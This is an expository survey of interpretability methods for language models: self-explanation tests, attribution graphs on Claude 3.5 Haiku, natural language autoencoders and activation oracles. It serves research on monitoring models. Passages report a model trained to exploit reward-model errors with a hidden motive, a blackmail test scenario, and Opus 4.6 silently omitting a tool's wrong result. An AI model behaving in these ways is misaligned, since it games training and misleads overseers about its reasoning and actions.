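### What a correct prediction shows about causes

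An explanation can improve predictions of a model's answers even if it isn't based on any knowledge of how the model works. The predictors tended to expect too many changes. When the answer actually stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change in 38.8% of cases without an explanation and 20.4% with one. Any reasonable argument for the original answer might have reduced these errors.

To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer.

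| Model family | Gain with own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the outside model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. In most families, part of the advantage may come from the model's own written reasoning, which the outside model could not see. The Gemma 3 models write no separate reasoning and still had an advantage, though it was the smallest.

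The table also shows that most of the gain requires no such knowledge, since outside explanations achieved about 88% to 95% of it. Two models that give the same diagnosis probably rely on similar features, and a general account of what matters in heart disease will often fit both. The overall gain of about a third is therefore good evidence that the explanations are useful for prediction, but only the remaining few points suggest that a model can report something about itself that an outsider could not have guessed.

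As with AXE, correct predictions don't show that an explanation names the right cause, since the feature it cites may only correlate with the one the model uses. Pairs of inputs that differ in only one feature are more informative, because any systematic change in the answer must come from that feature.

Predicting a model's answers from its explanation tests only the explanation's claims about the input, as do the measures that Shanklin and colleagues studied. For instance, a model may describe the addition method taught in school while its layers use another method, and no test of its answers alone would reveal the difference.

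Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is an average and may not give enough assurance where a single failure matters. The tests also did not cover answers longer than a choice between two options, or models with a reason to misreport. For one patient, changing the feature that the explanation cites and asking the model again tests the explanation more directly.

### Counterfactuals that models write themselves

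A model can also propose a counterfactual, a changed input that would have led it to a different answer. For example, someone can ask a model that refused a loan to rewrite the application so that the model would have approved it. Unlike a general statement of reasons, the rewrite implies a definite prediction about the model's own behaviour, and anyone with access to the model can test that prediction by submitting the rewritten application in a new conversation.

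A model can explain an answer by rewriting the input so that its answer would change. The rewrite is informative only if it reverses the answer and changes no more than necessary. An applicant who earns £30,000 learns little from hearing that she would have been approved on £90,000 if the model would also have approved her on £38,000. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports that models usually reversed their answer but changed far more than they needed to. When asked for the smallest sufficient change, they tended to change too little, and the answer stayed the same. *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that when models were given their own rewritten inputs, they often didn't give the answer the rewrite was meant to produce.

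An applicant who trusted the smaller figure might earn an extra £1,000 and be refused again. A lender could prevent this by running the model on the rewritten application before sending the explanation, several times if the answers vary. If the model still refuses the application, the lender can use the method Wachter and colleagues proposed to search for a change that works. That method doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself.

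## Tracing the computation inside the network

Tests that compare inputs with outputs can't show which steps a network took in between, and the activations of single neurons are hard to interpret. To address this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, train a more readable model to imitate parts of the original. They then draw an attribution graph, which shows the parts of the readable model that led to a particular token and the links between them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Both papers come from Anthropic, which makes the model.

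Other groups can now try the method. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that draws these graphs for models with public weights. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs, reports that researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire AI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have worked to replicate and extend the results.

### The replacement model

Besides its attention step, each layer of a language model usually has a block of neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which processes each position in the text separately. Ameisen and colleagues replace only the MLPs. In their place they train a much larger set of units, called features, most of which are inactive at any one time. A feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the imitated output of that layer and every later one. Training minimises

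loss = Σ over layers of ‖ŷ − y‖² + λ × sparsity penalty

Here y is the MLP's actual output and ŷ is the features' approximation of it. The penalty grows with the number and strength of active features. It favours features that respond to few things, which makes them easier for people to label.

The imitation is imperfect. For Haiku, the largest version had 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and an average reconstruction error of 21.7%. For a smaller, 18-layer research model, a version with 10 million features had an error of about 11.5%. When the features replaced this smaller model's MLPs, the most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. The researchers had left out easy prompts, where the original was at least 80% confident, but a replacement that disagrees this often can't explain the original by itself.

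Because the replacement model imitates the original imperfectly, researchers correct it for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record how much the replacement differs from it at each layer and position, and add those differences back as fixed error terms. They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the two models take the same steps, because even a very bad imitation would match after this correction.

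The error terms have no readable meaning, and they sometimes make up most of the graph. In one case, a user asked Haiku in garbled spelling to write a program that steals passwords, and the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error term, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

### How the graph links features

Once the attention patterns and error terms are fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is a simple product:

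link from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight adds up all the direct routes by which the output of feature s reaches feature t. Suppose a feature for "Texas" has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the word "Austin". The link between them is the product, 2. If a feature for "capital" contributes 3 and an error term contributes −1, the "Austin" feature receives 4 in total. The links into a feature always add up to its total input.

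Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can't show why the model attended to one part of the text rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" showed a feature that responds to text following "(b)". It did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, because that information affected the answer by changing where the model attended. They report many cases where this makes the graphs "essentially useless".

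The standard graph also leaves out inactive features, although a feature can matter because something switched it off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model invented a fact about someone, a researcher would need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin, but this method requires researchers to already have an idea of what to compare.

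### Pruning and labelling

The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links. A program estimates how much each node influences the output along all routes, then prunes all but the most influential nodes and links. By default it keeps nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence, which typically leaves one in ten nodes and one in 500 links. The table shows how different settings changed the graph for a prompt in which the model completed an acronym. Completeness is the share of the inputs to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

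| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers then label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them and checking which tokens they promote. They group similar features by hand and publish a simplified diagram of the groups. This diagram shows much less than the pruned graph contains. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how well such diagrams account for the output.

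The labels are often less precise than they look. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during". A true "say during" feature would be active on all twelve, but they found none that was. One feature that they grouped under Michael Jordan responds more strongly to the word "synergy". They accept such features if the part of their behaviour that matters for the prompt fits the group, but another researcher might judge the fit differently.

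### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a good test of labels because researchers can test a feature on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when it is active. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows two main kinds of parallel pathway. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a sum near 92. The other works with last digits, where a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a feature for "the sum ends in 5", and the two results together give 95.

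Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in school, and the model's training data contains many descriptions of it. When the researchers made a graph for the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same parallel pathways as before and no carrying.

The graph describes the replacement model, so on its own it would be weak evidence against the model's account. Ameisen and colleagues therefore changed the features during a run of Haiku itself. Suppressing the features for the 6 in 36 disrupted the last-digit pathway but left the rough-size pathway mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. That answer is consistent with the model now adding 9 and 9 to get the last digit. But suppressing the 9 in 59 gave 91, when the same reasoning would give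 92, and the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers. The experiments are good evidence that Haiku computes the last digit and the rough size separately, but weaker evidence about the details of either pathway.

The addition example also shows how easily people mislabel features. The researchers had looked only at ordinary text samples and thought the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" meant "the sum ends in 5", because a 5 often came next. The plot of all 10,000 additions exposed the mistake, but no such complete test exists for a feature labelled "harmful request".

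Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to automate the comparison between what a model writes and what it computes. Their program traces a few informative tokens in each sentence of a chain of thought, turns the resulting graphs into a summary of the internal steps, and measures how much the structure of that summary differs from the structure of the written steps. They report better detection than earlier methods on four datasets. But the program gives the whole text a single score, so it doesn't identify which statement is false, whereas the tracing in the addition example does.

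### What interventions on the original model confirmed

The clearest confirmation comes from the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, Haiku appears to get from Dallas to Texas, then combine Texas with "capital" to produce "Austin", while also using a shortcut from Dallas. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features in the original model, the Texas features weakened but the features for naming a capital hardly changed. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link from Dallas to Austin could not explain.

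They found a similar effect in rhyming poems, where features for a possible final word were active before the model began writing the line. In a sample of 25 poems, adding the features for "rabbit" or "green" at that point made the line end in the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model didn't plan ahead in the rest or their features missed the planning.

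These interventions often require unnaturally large changes to a feature. Setting it to zero may barely change the output, so researchers commonly set it to a negative multiple of its original value. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but not how much it contributed in the normal run. Researchers also choose the layers where the intervention has the most effect. They hold the attention patterns fixed, so the test can't reveal effects that pass through attention. Some agreement between the graph and the intervention is automatic because both use the same weights, so a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass the test. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's final output.

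Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on the 18-layer model. For 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and compared each feature's effect on later features with its influence in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph was a fairly good guide to which effects would be large. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes in activation were similar in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. After several layers, the two models differed much more. A graph is therefore more reliable for a short stretch of the calculation than for a long chain from the prompt to the answer.

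Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they admit that this is hard to quantify. The examples they published are successes, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model did. A researcher looking for interesting mechanisms can try another prompt when a graph is unreadable, but someone who needs an explanation of one particular output can't.

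### Scoring the labels

*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human labelling with an automated process. For each neuron in the graph, a program calculates which earlier tokens contributed to its activation and which possible next tokens it promoted. Another program groups neurons with similar patterns, and a language model proposes a description of each group. A second language model tests each description by using it and the prompts to predict the group's scores. The description's grade is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

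Arora and colleagues tried this on questions about state capitals, using Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. The table compares the automated descriptions with human-written labels for some of the eight groups.

| Group | Input scores, human label | Input scores, automated | Output scores, human label | Output scores, automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 0.925 | 0.871 | 0.951 | 0.997 |
| State | 0.933 | 0.981 | 0.477 | 0.810 |
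| Say "Austin" | 0.665 | 0.437 | 0.598 | 0.598 |
| Average of all eight | 0.779 | 0.774 | 0.648 | 0.812 |

On average, the automated descriptions did as well as the human ones at predicting what activates a group and better at predicting what it promotes. Part of the advantage may come from selection, since the program generates several descriptions and keeps the one with the best grade. A person still chooses the number of groups. A high grade means that a description matches the attribution scores, which the program estimates from gradients. If those scores misrepresent the network, a description that matches them will too.

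The paper also gives a reason to distrust labels based on short snippets of text. The eight preceding tokens accounted well for a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. In later layers, activations depended more on text further back, which someone reading a snippet would not see.

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how many examples it takes to trust a label in an image network. They imagine a chest X-ray model whose neuron for "lung opacity" in fact responds to a hospital's markings. If a label's accuracy is the share of images on which the neuron and the concept agree, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the measured accuracy of every candidate label is within

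r = √( ln(2|C| / δ) / 2n )

of its true value, where |C| is the number of candidate labels and n the number of randomly drawn images. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023, so every estimate should be within 2.3 percentage points.

A label can be bad even when its accuracy is measured well. In one simulation, a neuron is active on 5% of images, a rare concept appears in 0.1%, and the two occur together in 0.09%.

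| | Concept absent | Concept present |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron inactive | 94.99% | 0.01% |
| Neuron active | 4.91% | 0.09% |

The label agrees with the neuron on 95.08% of images, mostly because the neuron is usually inactive and the concept usually absent. But when the neuron is active, which happens on 5% of images, the concept is present only 1.8% of the time. So someone who explained a single diagnosis by saying "the neuron for this concept was active" would nearly always be wrong to imply that the image contained the concept. Other measures, such as precision, would show this, but they need more data when the concept is rare or the neuron is rarely active. Yan and colleagues also propose resampling the images many times to produce a set of possible labels that has a guaranteed probability of including the right one.

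### A test on an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the same kind of tracing to FLUX.1, which turns random noise into an image over several steps. Each graph explains why one feature activates at one place and one step, not the whole image, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a powerful chip.

Their tests are stricter in two ways. When they suppress or amplify a feature, the later layers and the attention steps run normally, so the change can spread through the network by any route. They also judge the finished image. In ten experiments, people compared pairs of images without knowing which came from the altered run, and chose from a list of answers fixed in advance. Mazur and colleagues say they kept a graph if it suggested a testable hypothesis, whether or not the test succeeded. But they selected the cases after inspecting about 2,000 features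 and building about 150 graphs, so the cases are still not a random sample.

One experiment tested a colour prior, a model's tendency to give an object a particular colour. Changing features chosen from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone, and destroyed the object less often than changing an equal number of features chosen because they tended to be active at the same time. The second comparison matters because changing enough features will alter almost any image. It suggests that the graph's links carried information beyond a list of active features. It doesn't show that every link was correct, because a graph can identify useful features and still be wrong about how they affect each other.

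### Several circuits that pass the same test

A circuit is a part of a network that researchers identify as responsible for some behaviour. Many studies accept a circuit if it still reproduces the network's answers after the rest of the network is removed. Méloux and colleagues argued in 2025 that this kind of test often doesn't single out one explanation. They examined very small networks, where they could list every candidate, and found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour and that one circuit could fit several descriptions.

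For example, suppose a network answers yes when exactly one of two inputs, a and b, is present. Its four internal units have the values in the table.

| a | b | Only a | Only b | At least one | Both | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

score = ½ × (only a + only b) + ½ × (at least one − both)

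The network answers yes if the score is above ¼. If a researcher removes "at least one" and "both", the scores become 0, ½, ½ and 0, and all four answers stay the same. The same happens if the researcher removes "only a" and "only b" instead. One researcher could therefore report that the network checks for "only a" and "only b", and another that it checks for "at least one" and rules out "both". Either circuit gives the same answers as the network on every possible input, but is only part of the network's method.

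The harm from an incomplete explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Suppose a lender's network can reach the same refusal through two computations, one based on income and the other on postcode. An auditor who found the income computation, saw that it reproduced every decision and looked no further would wrongly conclude that postcode played no part.

One reply is to use a stricter test that measures scores instead of final answers. With only a present, removing either the "only a" unit or the "at least one" unit lowers the score from 1 to ½. Neither circuit alone predicts both drops, so the test would reveal that each is incomplete. An attribution graph would also show both units, because it starts with everything active and adds up the contributions. Méloux and colleagues consider another reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control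 the model. That is reasonable for a developer who wants to fix a behaviour, but it doesn't help the auditor.

Attribution graphs have a similar problem because they depend on which replacement model someone trains. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a replacement model with separate features for each layer shows a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. A replacement model whose features span several layers merges these into features at the first layer. The merged path is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues point out that it hides a loop in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If that loop exists in the original model, the more readable graph is less faithful to that model.

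### Readable features in random networks

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders, which are related to the features described here, produced similarly interpretable features for language models with random weights and for trained ones. An interpretable feature is therefore not evidence that the network learned anything, just as the image maps were not evidence when they looked the same after researchers randomised the weights. Text has structure of its own, and a feature that responds to one common word will be easy to label even if the network does nothing useful with it.

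Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, cite further evidence from Korznikov and colleagues. Autoencoders trained on the same network from different random starting points learned different features, and partly random autoencoders matched fully trained ones on some standard tests, including one that involves editing the model's behaviour. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, a company that develops an alternative, so they stand to benefit from this criticism.

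These findings undermine the argument that features must be real because people can label them. They are weaker evidence against specific predictions that researchers confirm in the original model, because swapping random features between two prompts would be very unlikely to turn "Austin" into "Sacramento". But the findings show that an edit which merely changes the output proves little, and that researchers should compare it with an equally strong edit to other features, as Mazur and colleagues did.

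### Building a model to be readable

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should use readable models instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matched an opaque model completely could replace it, and one that matches on 90% of cases is wrong on the other 10%. One of her examples is predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. On data from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system with a secret formula. With the short rules, a defendant could read the exact rule that produced the prediction, though it might still be unfair.

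Rudin concedes that readable models can take more computation to find and more knowledge of the subject to design. Her claim that they need not be less accurate is best supported for tables of meaningful features, such as age or income, and nobody can write a few rules that predict the next word of a text.

Madsen and colleagues try to make a language model partly readable from the start. In August 2026 they described Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Before training it, they built a library of over 33,000 concepts, such as "state elections" or "sarcasm", and used another program to label the training text with them. Just before the output, the model has to express its activations largely in terms of concepts, and each possible token gets a score

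score = sum of the concepts' contributions + remainder

For example, the score for "goal" might be 2.0 from "football", 0.3 from "ambition" and 0.7 from the remainder, for a total of 3.0. Removing "football" would lower the score to exactly 1.0.

They define faithfulness by two conditions. Agreement requires the explanation to predict the effect of a change before anyone makes it:

| actual change in score − predicted change | ≤ ξ

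where ξ is the error one is willing to accept. Validity requires the change to be of a kind that the model met in training. Steerling-8B learned by filling in words that the training program had hidden at random, so hiding a word to measure its importance doesn't create the unfamiliar inputs that weaken ordinary deletion tests.

Both conditions apply only to the changes someone specifies. When either of two words is enough to produce an output, scores from hiding one word at a time still can't predict the effect of hiding both.

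The company trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computing power, and reported a small performance penalty that did not grow with scale. Larger models also did better on the company's own measures of readability. Steerling-8B, whose concept layer takes up 4% of its parameters, scored within about 10% of the average of similar-sized open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. All these results come from the developer, and the claim that the penalty would stay small for much larger models is a projection.

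A concept's name can also describe it incompletely, which Madsen and colleagues call a failure of semantic faithfulness. In their example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. The arithmetic would still correctly predict the effect of removing the concept, but a reader would miss part of the reason for the output. Their full definition of an interpretable model requires accurate names and a report of how much of the output the concepts leave unexplained.

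They do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The exact sum of concept contributions covers only the last step, and the many layers that decide how strongly each concept applies are an ordinary network. If such a model added 36 and 59, the contributions could show that a concept such as arithmetic had raised the score for "95", but not whether the model had carried the 1.

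## Turning internal activations into sentences

People still have to read an attribution graph and label its parts. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe an activation directly in English. An autoencoder compresses its input and then tries to restore it. In their natural language autoencoder (NLA), the compressed form is a short text. Each text describes the activation at one layer and one token, so explaining a whole answer means reading texts for many tokens.

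### How the training works

The method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses three copies of one language model. The first, the target, stays unchanged and supplies the activations. The second, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The third, the reconstructor, reads only those passages and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises

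loss = the average over h and z of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is an activation, z is a text the verbalizer writes for it, and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt to rebuild h. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the researchers reward texts that allow a good reconstruction.

A fresh copy of the model writes nonsense when given an activation as input, so training begins with a stage in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses. In the second stage, the verbalizer writes several texts for each activation, and training makes it more likely to write texts that lead to a small reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns from the same texts. Some early runs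 without the first stage ended in garbled text even though the reconstruction was improving, so reducing the reconstruction error is not enough to keep the text readable.

The researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − loss / (the average over h of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing that average, and 1 means it is perfect. The first stage typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs in the paper reach 0.6 to 0.8.

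### Reconstruction as a test of truth

With an FVE of 0.7, the average squared error is 30% of what one would get by always guessing the average activation, so the texts must carry a lot of information about the activations they came from. But this doesn't mean that 70% of their claims are true. The figure is also an average, so the reconstruction of any one activation may be much worse.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a text can contain enough information to identify an activation and still describe it wrongly. For example, the verbalizer might name a particular Korean king whenever a passage is about Korean history, whether or not he appears in it. The reconstructor could learn that his name stands for Korean history and rebuild the activation accurately even when the description is false.

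In an experiment in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), changing one claim in a true account to a false one increased the reconstruction's error by only 0.06 degrees, measured as an angle from the true activation. Substituting the account of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Picking the right activation out of 40 succeeded 95.0% of the time with the original accounts and 94.9% with the falsified ones. The experiment used a surrogate for scoring, so it is only indirect evidence about the NLAs that Anthropic uses.

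Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the verbalizer and reconstructor had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but it doesn't show that the texts are accurate, since a French translation would preserve an error such as naming the wrong king.

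In an informal experiment from 2026, researchers trained two NLAs for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary guesses by Claude, and the other from guesses that Claude had deliberately made false. After training, their FVEs were nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a judge model rated only 7.6% of the first NLA's claims and 0.7% of the second's as true. Even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may explain much of the similarity in FVE. A third NLA, which started from only the part of each guess about the end of the passage, reached an FVE of 0.67.

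The experiment used one old model and little training data, and its truth rates are far below those for Anthropic's larger models. But it shows that two NLAs can have almost the same FVE even when one makes about ten times as many true claims as the other. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore assesses faithfulness one claim at a time, checking whether each claim is true of the activation and grounded in it.

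### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, train such models on about a million examples with known answers. For instance, they take activations from a conversation in which the model was told to be formal, and ask the oracle what tone the assistant uses. In other examples, they ask whether a film review is positive, or which words came before or after the activations.

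Training on questions with known answers provides a direct check on accuracy, which NLAs lack. But researchers can only write such questions when they already know what the activation should contain, and they have to hope that the oracle's skill carries over to cases where they don't.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may also get the right answer by reconstructing the input text from the activation and answering from that text, as anyone with the text could. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave the models only a person's name and asked the oracle for a fact such as the person's favourite food. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training, and one for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The oracles therefore recovered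 some information that was not in the text, but most of their answers were wrong. Karvonen and colleagues add that the oracles often guess because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

A question can also prompt a false answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their own oracles about a model's reply to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names. Simple rewordings of questions changed their oracles' test scores by up to 10%. An NLA receives no question that could suggest an answer, but its explanation may leave out what the reader wants to know.

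### Hypotheses that checks confirmed

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case, the NLA's texts referred to Russian well before the message mentioned vodka, and the model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the texts repeatedly mentioned the language the model would reply in and almost never mentioned any other foreign language.

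This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language, and they later found such examples. That is a strong result for the NLA because its texts led them to a problem in the training data that they could verify. Testing whether those examples caused the Russian reply would require retraining the model without them.

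The researchers also tested whether editing an explanation could change the output. Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the NLA's text at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's real activation:

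new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

Δ is the edited reconstruction minus the original one, and α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme.

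The experiment is evidence that the references to a rabbit matched something that affected the rhyme. It doesn't support the rest of the text, which included the line "Wearing my white jacket" even though nothing like it appeared in the prompt. The edit may simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, since the edited text contained it.

A second experiment avoids that problem because the edit did not name the new answer. The user asked for an odd number, but the system's instructions stated that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's text made odd answers more common, and worked better than a random change to the activation. However, the model's original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

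### The auditing benchmark

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether NLAs help to find a model's hidden motive. Researchers in an earlier study had trained the test model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit supposed errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's replies during training. The model had many odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes. An AI agent acted as the auditor and succeeded if it found the motive behind these habits.

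According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even with other tools for inspecting the model. The NLA's own training data didn't mention the motive. At least 85% of the audits using the NLA still failed, and it didn't help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits.

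The result also depended on the layer. The researchers used a layer where earlier work had located a feature for reward-model errors, and explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models. Someone investigating an unfamiliar output would not have earlier work to guide the choice of layer.

NLAs can also miss thoughts that the model states in its written reasoning. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA's texts mentioned this suspicion. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response, but even the texts for tokens next to the written suspicion did not mention it. So if an NLA's text doesn't mention a consideration, that is weak evidence that the model ignored it.

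### How often the explanations confabulate

To measure confabulation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary texts. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, picked out the claims the NLA made about each text and checked them. About 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those naming a person, place or other entity and 24% of those giving a specific detail. False claims were usually related to the topic. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

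Removing a true claim from an explanation tended to harm the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the effect was too noisy to check individual claims. Looking for repetition was more practical, because claims that also appeared in the explanations for nearby tokens were more likely to be true.

The researchers therefore read the explanations for their themes and give more weight to claims that recur across tokens. They check claims about the input against the input itself, and try to confirm claims about the model by other methods. In one case, they gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a code-running tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.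 The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive.

These rules come from claims about the input, which can be checked by reading it. Nobody has comparable truth rates for claims about what the model intended or believed, which readers would most want to rely on. A repeated claim is also weaker evidence than it looks, because activations at neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information and could lead the verbalizer to repeat the same mistake.

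The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during Anthropic's training. But in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models and found that unsupported details increased with standard training, even as the explanations became more useful for predicting what the model would do. They report that basing the training signal on a distribution of possible activations, instead of a single one, curbed the increase.

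### Rewarding true claims

Another remedy is to reward the verbalizer for accurate details. In an informal experiment with Qwen 3.6-27B, a researcher replaced the names, numbers and quotations in an NLA's texts with others of the same kind, which lowered the FVE by 0.219. Changing the topics and styles instead lowered it by only 0.072. The reconstructor therefore relied heavily on the specific details, although about 90% of them had no support in the input. The researcher then added a reward for details that appeared word for word in the input. The share of details meeting this standard rose from 12% to 42%, and the FVE stayed at about 0.42.

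*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) uses a language model as the judge instead of exact matching. This isn't an independent test, because Mossing works at Anthropic and Bazzani did the work in an Anthropic fellowship. When they applied the reward throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. Applying it only for a short final phase substantially improved accuracy without making the texts much vaguer.

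Both rewards check claims against text. Bazzani and Mossing tell the judge that uncheckable claims, including those about the model's inner state, "earn nothing and cost nothing". An NLA trained this way may describe a loan application more accurately without getting better at explaining why the model refused it. Readers who notice that its checkable claims are right might then trust its other claims too much.

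Bazzani and Mossing also found that better reconstruction does not always make an NLA more useful. With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the texts became less informative about how Qwen3-8B had solved mathematics problems. The texts still contain useful information. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B predicted a writer's age group, native language or historical period more accurately from the NLA's texts than from the writing itself.

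### Whether an influence changed the answer

Explaining why a model gave an answer often requires knowing whether a particular influence changed it. Sood's *Natural Language Autoencoders can verbalize influence but don't report whether it changed the outcome* is an informal study of two published NLAs, one for a Qwen model and one for a Gemma model. Sood asked each model opinion questions with and without an influence, such as a claim that most people in a survey had chosen option C, and counted an answer as swayed if it moved to the suggested option.

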